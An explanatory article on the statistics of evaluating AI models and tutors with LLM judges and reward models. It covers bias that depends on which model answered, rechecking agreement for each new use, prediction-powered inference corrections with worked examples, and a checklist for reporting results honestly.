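A score that is often wrong about single answers can still identify the better AI model, provided its errors have nothing to do with which model wrote the answer. Let w be the share of prompts on which A's answer is really better, and let a be the probability that the score picks the better answer. If a is the same whichever model has the better answer, the score will favor A on this share of prompts:

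wa + (1 − w)(1 − a) = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(w − 0.5)

If A is better on 60% of prompts and the score is right 65% of the time, A scores higher on 53% of them. The errors shrink A's lead, measured from 50%, from 10 points to 3, but A stays ahead as long as the score is right more than half the time. With enough prompts, even a 3-point lead is easy to detect.

Now suppose B's answers are more polished. The score picks the better answer 80% of the time when it is B's, but only 55% of the time when it is A's. Its overall accuracy is still 65%, because 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.65. But it now favors A on only 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 41% of prompts, so it ranks the worse model first. More prompts make this wrong result look more certain:

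| Number of prompts | A's win rate if errors are unrelated to the model (95% interval) | A's win rate if B is more polished (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43–63% | 31–51% |
| 1,000 | 50–56% | 38–44% |
| 10,000 | 52–54% | 40–42% |

We can't tell from a pairwise accuracy of 65% which of these cases we are in. To find out, we would have to measure accuracy separately for prompts where A's answer is better and prompts where B's is.

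*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) shows that treating two models identically is enough for a scorer to rank them correctly when answers are graded only right or wrong, but not when there are three or more grades. Suppose teachers give 0 for a wrong reply, 1 for a partly right one and 2 for a right one, while the scorer gives 0, 1.5 and 2. If all of tutor A's replies are partly right, the teachers' average is 1 and the scorer's is 1.5. If 55% of tutor B's replies are right and the rest are wrong, both averages are 1.1. The scorer therefore ranks A well ahead, although B is better.

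### How often rankings hold up in practice

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested whether judges can be wrong about individual answers but still right about models. Five LLM judges compared answers from nine AI models in 4,000 Chatbot Arena matches, each with one existing human vote. The table shows how closely the judges agreed with voters about single matches, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and about the models. The votes showed a clear winner for 23 pairs of models.

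| Judge | Agreement on single matches (kappa) | Model pairs ranked differently from the votes, out of 36 | Clear verdicts that matched the clear human winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 2 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 6 | 17 of 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 6 | 15 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 15 | 7 of 14 |

Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed only modestly with single votes, probably in part because one person's vote is noisy, but they ranked the models almost as the voters did. With 25 verdicts per pair, each reliably found the human winner for 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight of them required samples of 50 or more human votes.

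Luna's errors depended on which model had answered. It scored Anthropic's models about 0.25 higher than voters did, on a scale where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. Even with the largest samples Han and Kim tried, up to 100 verdicts per pair, Luna didn't reliably pick the voters' winner for 16 of the 23 pairs. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of this. The votes also measure popularity, so a judge that disagrees with them could be giving more weight to correctness.

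Requiring two judges to agree can filter out a bad judge's mistakes, but it can't show that a verdict is right. Luna and Haiku reached the same clear verdict on eight of the 23 pairs and were right on seven of them, which left the other 15 pairs without a verdict. Flash-Lite and Haiku agreed on all 23 pairs, including the one they both got wrong.

Dou and colleagues also found that grades agreed more closely for whole models than for single conversations. They had GPT-4o play the student and then grade the tutor, and they compared its grades with those from real users. For mathematics tutoring, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.38 for single conversations, depending on how they set up the simulated student, but between 0.85 and 0.97 for the averages of the nine models.

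On document-writing tasks, the correlation between the nine models' average automatic grades and their average user ratings was only 0.17 to 0.47. Real users gave seven of the nine models nearly the same average rating, between 8.45 and 8.82, so there was little difference to detect. A score that agrees well with users' ratings of very unequal models is therefore only weak evidence that it can separate two strong ones.

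In the worst case, a bias towards one kind of system completely reverses the ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found this when LLM judges compared search systems. The judges ranked every system that used a language model to order its results above systems that should have beaten it.

### Measuring agreement again for each use

A reward model's scores may match people's preferences among ordinary answers but not among a new kind of answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested this with answers based on what an assistant remembers about its user. The researchers recruited 87 people, who supplied questions they had asked ChatGPT and notes about their lives and preferences. An AI model answered each question twice, once with some of these notes and once without. Participants then chose the answer they would rather receive.

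For 291 pairs in which the participant had a strong preference, the researchers compared those choices with the choices of two automatic scorers, which also saw the notes:

| Who chose | Share of pairs in which they chose the memory-based answer |
|---|---|
| Participants | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.2 as judge | 67.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% |

This Skywork model got 95% of the comparisons right on RM-Bench when the two answers had the same style. Here it agreed with participants on 52.9% of pairs, slightly less than the 55.0% it would have reached by always choosing the answer without memory. With the notes removed from its input, it favored the answers without memory instead, and its agreement rose only to 58.8%.

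A developer who relied on this score could report that memory made the assistant better in 81% of comparisons. That would accurately describe the reward model's scores but not the views of users, most of whom preferred the answer without memory. The figures don't apply to every memory feature, because the researchers selected pairs in which memory had changed the answer substantially. But a gap of 36 points is much too large to be due to chance.

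Checking agreement on one model's answers would not have been enough, because participants' preferences also depended on which model wrote the answers. In a larger set of comparisons that included weak preferences and ties, they chose the memory-based answer more often than the other when Claude Opus 5 wrote both (48% against 37%), but much less often when Gemini 3.1 Pro did (31% against 60%).

Smaller changes can matter too. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, treat a reward model's reliability as specific to a situation and test it separately under ten kinds of change, such as typing errors in the prompt. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well a reward model picked answers to mathematics prompts. For accuracy on easy chat prompts, the correlation was 0.29.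 (Another reward model stood in for human judgment in that experiment.)

A tutoring company that adds memory of past lessons, a new age group or a new subject should therefore collect new choices from students or teachers before it reuses an old agreement figure. About 200 pairs would be enough to detect a failure as large as the one with memory.

### Correcting a score with graded turns

When a score has a known kind of bias, a modest amount of expert grading can correct for it. Suppose a developer wants to know how often a small, cheap AI tutor gets the math right. The developer uses older graded turns to choose a cut-off on the helpfulness score, and predicts that every turn above the cut-off is correct. Of 5,000 new turns, 91% score above it.

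Teachers then grade another 250 turns, drawn at random from the same conversations:

| | Teachers say correct | Teachers say wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted correct | 202 | 26 | 228 |
| Predicted wrong | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 208 | 42 | 250 |

The predicted accuracy for these turns is 228/250 (91.2%), and the true accuracy is 208/250 (83.2%). The score therefore overstates accuracy by 8 points, so the corrected estimate for the tutor is 91 − 8 = 83%.

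This method is called prediction-powered inference. We use the graded turns to measure the score's average error, then subtract that error from the prediction for the ungraded turns. The result is unbiased even if the score is poor, as *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains. But the graded turns must be a random sample, and the grades must be right. If teachers overlook some mistakes, 83% will be too high.

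The estimate has two sources of uncertainty, one from the ungraded turns and one from the graded ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for right-or-wrong predictions. If p is the predicted rate on n ungraded turns, d is the share of the m graded turns where prediction and grade disagree, and g is the gap between the two rates, then

(standard error)² = p(1 − p)/n + (d − g²)/m

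The prediction and the grade disagree on 26 + 6 = 32 turns, so d = 0.128. This gives

0.91 × 0.09/5,000 + (0.128 − 0.08²)/250 = 0.000016 + 0.000486 = 0.000503

The square root is 0.022, so the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. Nearly all of it comes from the 250 graded turns, so scoring 50,000 more turns would barely reduce it.

The developer could also have ignored the score and used the teachers' grades alone. The standard error would then be √(0.832 × 0.168/250), or 2.4 points. The table compares the options, including a weighted version of the correction:

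| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score's prediction, uncorrected | 91.0% | 0.4 points | 90.2–91.8% |
| Graded turns alone | 83.2% | 2.4 points | 78.6–87.8% |
| Prediction minus 8 points | 83.0% | 2.2 points | 78.6–87.4% |
| Correction with the best weight | 83.1% | 2.1 points | 79.0–87.2% |

The uncorrected prediction has by far the narrowest interval, but it is centered on the wrong value. The correction fixes this, though the teachers' grades alone could also have given a correctly centered interval. Using the score as well only makes that interval slightly narrower.

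The intervals assume that the turns are independent, so they would be too narrow if many of the turns came from the same conversations.

This sample would be too small for a tutor that makes as few errors as LearnLM, because 250 turns would usually contain none. Finding no errors would only show that the error rate is probably below about 1.2%. Grading the turns that a judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest, would work better.

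### How much grading a score can save

Subtracting the full error isn't always the best way to use a score. If the predictions are unrelated to which turns are correct, subtracting the error only adds noise. In the example, a score that marked 91% of turns correct at random would raise the standard error to 3.0 points, higher than it would be with no score.

*PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the predictions a weight λ:

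estimate = graded average + λ × (predicted rate on ungraded turns − predicted rate on graded turns)

With λ = 1, this is the subtraction above, since 83.2 + (91.0 − 91.2) = 83.0. With λ = 0, it uses only the grades. The best weight in our example is about 0.58. With a large enough sample, the estimate using the best weight is never worse than the estimate from the grades alone, according to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026).

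With many ungraded turns, the predicted rate on them is almost exactly known, and the remaining uncertainty comes from the graded turns. Write y for a turn's grade (1 if correct, 0 if not) and ŷ for the prediction. The variance of the estimate is then

[Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, ŷ) + λ² Var(ŷ)] / m

This is smallest when λ = Cov(y, ŷ)/Var(ŷ), which is the slope we would get by fitting a line that predicts the grades from the score. Putting that value into the formula gives

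Var(y)(1 − ρ²) / m

where ρ is the correlation between prediction and grade. The standard error is therefore √(1 − ρ²) times what it would be with the graded turns alone. The share of grading saved is ρ², because m(1 − ρ²) graded turns with the score are as informative as m without it.

| Correlation between prediction and grade | Standard error falls by | Grading saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1% |
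| 0.3 | 5% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 64% |

In the worked example, the score's correlation with correctness is 0.46. To get a margin of error of 2 points, the developer would need about 1,340 graded turns without the score and about 1,050 with it. If the score barely correlated with correctness, the developer would need almost as many graded turns with it as without it, no matter how many turns it scored.

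Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured how many human votes could be saved when judging which of two chatbots gave the better answer. Three reward models and GPT-4, used without further training, saved between 6% and 12% of the votes on average, which corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.24 to 0.35. Training one of the reward models on votes about other chatbots raised its saving on Chatbot Arena from 8% to 25%. These reward models were built to predict preferences, as they did here, so a helpfulness score might well save less when the grades are about correctness.

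A small pilot is enough to estimate the saving. If 100 graded turns suggest that the correlation is near zero, the developer can stop scoring and spend the money on teachers.

### Comparing two tutors

Each tutor needs its own graded turns. Suppose the developer applies tutor A's 8-point correction to tutor B, whose replies are more polished. B's predicted rate is 94% and its true rate is 80%. Subtracting 8 points gives B 86%, which puts it ahead of A's 83% even though B's true rate is lower.

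Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an error of this kind with real models. An LLM judge marked biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and Fiedler compared several estimates of the difference in their accuracy with the true difference, which was 4.8 points in Gemma's favor.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
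| Judge's error rates, measured once and used for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Weighted correction, with separate grades for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected judge and the shared correction both favored the wrong model with apparent confidence. Separate grades put the right model ahead, but by too much. The judge was nearly useless on Gemma's answers. In such a case, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for the method that gives the most favorable result.

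Fiedler recommends checking the judge on each model before trusting any correction. A simple measure is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus 1. A judge that guesses gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. The biology judge got 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen. In our worked example, the reward model accepts 202 of 208 correct turns and rejects 16 of 42 wrong ones, which gives 0.35.

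The difference between two scores is also less certain than either score. If each tutor has 250 graded turns and a standard error of 2.1 points, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so a lead of less than 6 points could easily be due to chance. Grading both tutors' replies to the same messages would usually reduce the standard error of the difference somewhat.

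### What to report

Fiedler gives a reporting checklist for LLM judges. The list below draws on it and adds what a reader would need to judge a claim about a tutor:

1. The exact claim, and whether it is about the scorer, its raters, the intended users, correctness or learning.
2. The name and version of the reward model or LLM judge, with a judge's full instructions.
3. Where the prompts came from, and whether every AI model answered the same ones.
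4. The average difference and the win rate, with confidence intervals that allow for related turns.
5. How often the score agrees with the intended users or with experts, measured separately for each model's answers.
6. Whether anyone used this score or a similar one to train the model, filter its data or choose between versions.
7. The rate of correct replies, how many turns people graded, how they chose those turns, and any correction applied.
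8. How often the tutor gave answers away, and how often it gave a useful next step.
9. Which of the five claims nobody has tested.

A score should be reported together with its limits, because people repeat results in places that have no room for the details. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* warns that a result can turn into a larger claim as it moves from a paper to a platform or a news story. A result is harder to exaggerate when the same short statement includes its limits.

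Suppose the developer of tutor A writes: "Tutor A is 91% accurate and more helpful than tutor B, so students will learn more with it." The reward model scored A's reply higher on 58% of 5,000 shared messages, and teachers graded 250 of A's turns. Nobody graded B's turns, asked students which tutor they preferred or tested what they learned. A version that fits this evidence would be:

"On 5,000 student messages, our reward model scored tutor A's reply above tutor B's 58% of the time (95% interval, 57% to 59%). Based on teachers' grades for a random sample of 250 turns, we estimate that 83% of A's replies are mathematically correct (79% to 87%). We have not measured B's accuracy, students' preferences or how much students learn from either tutor."
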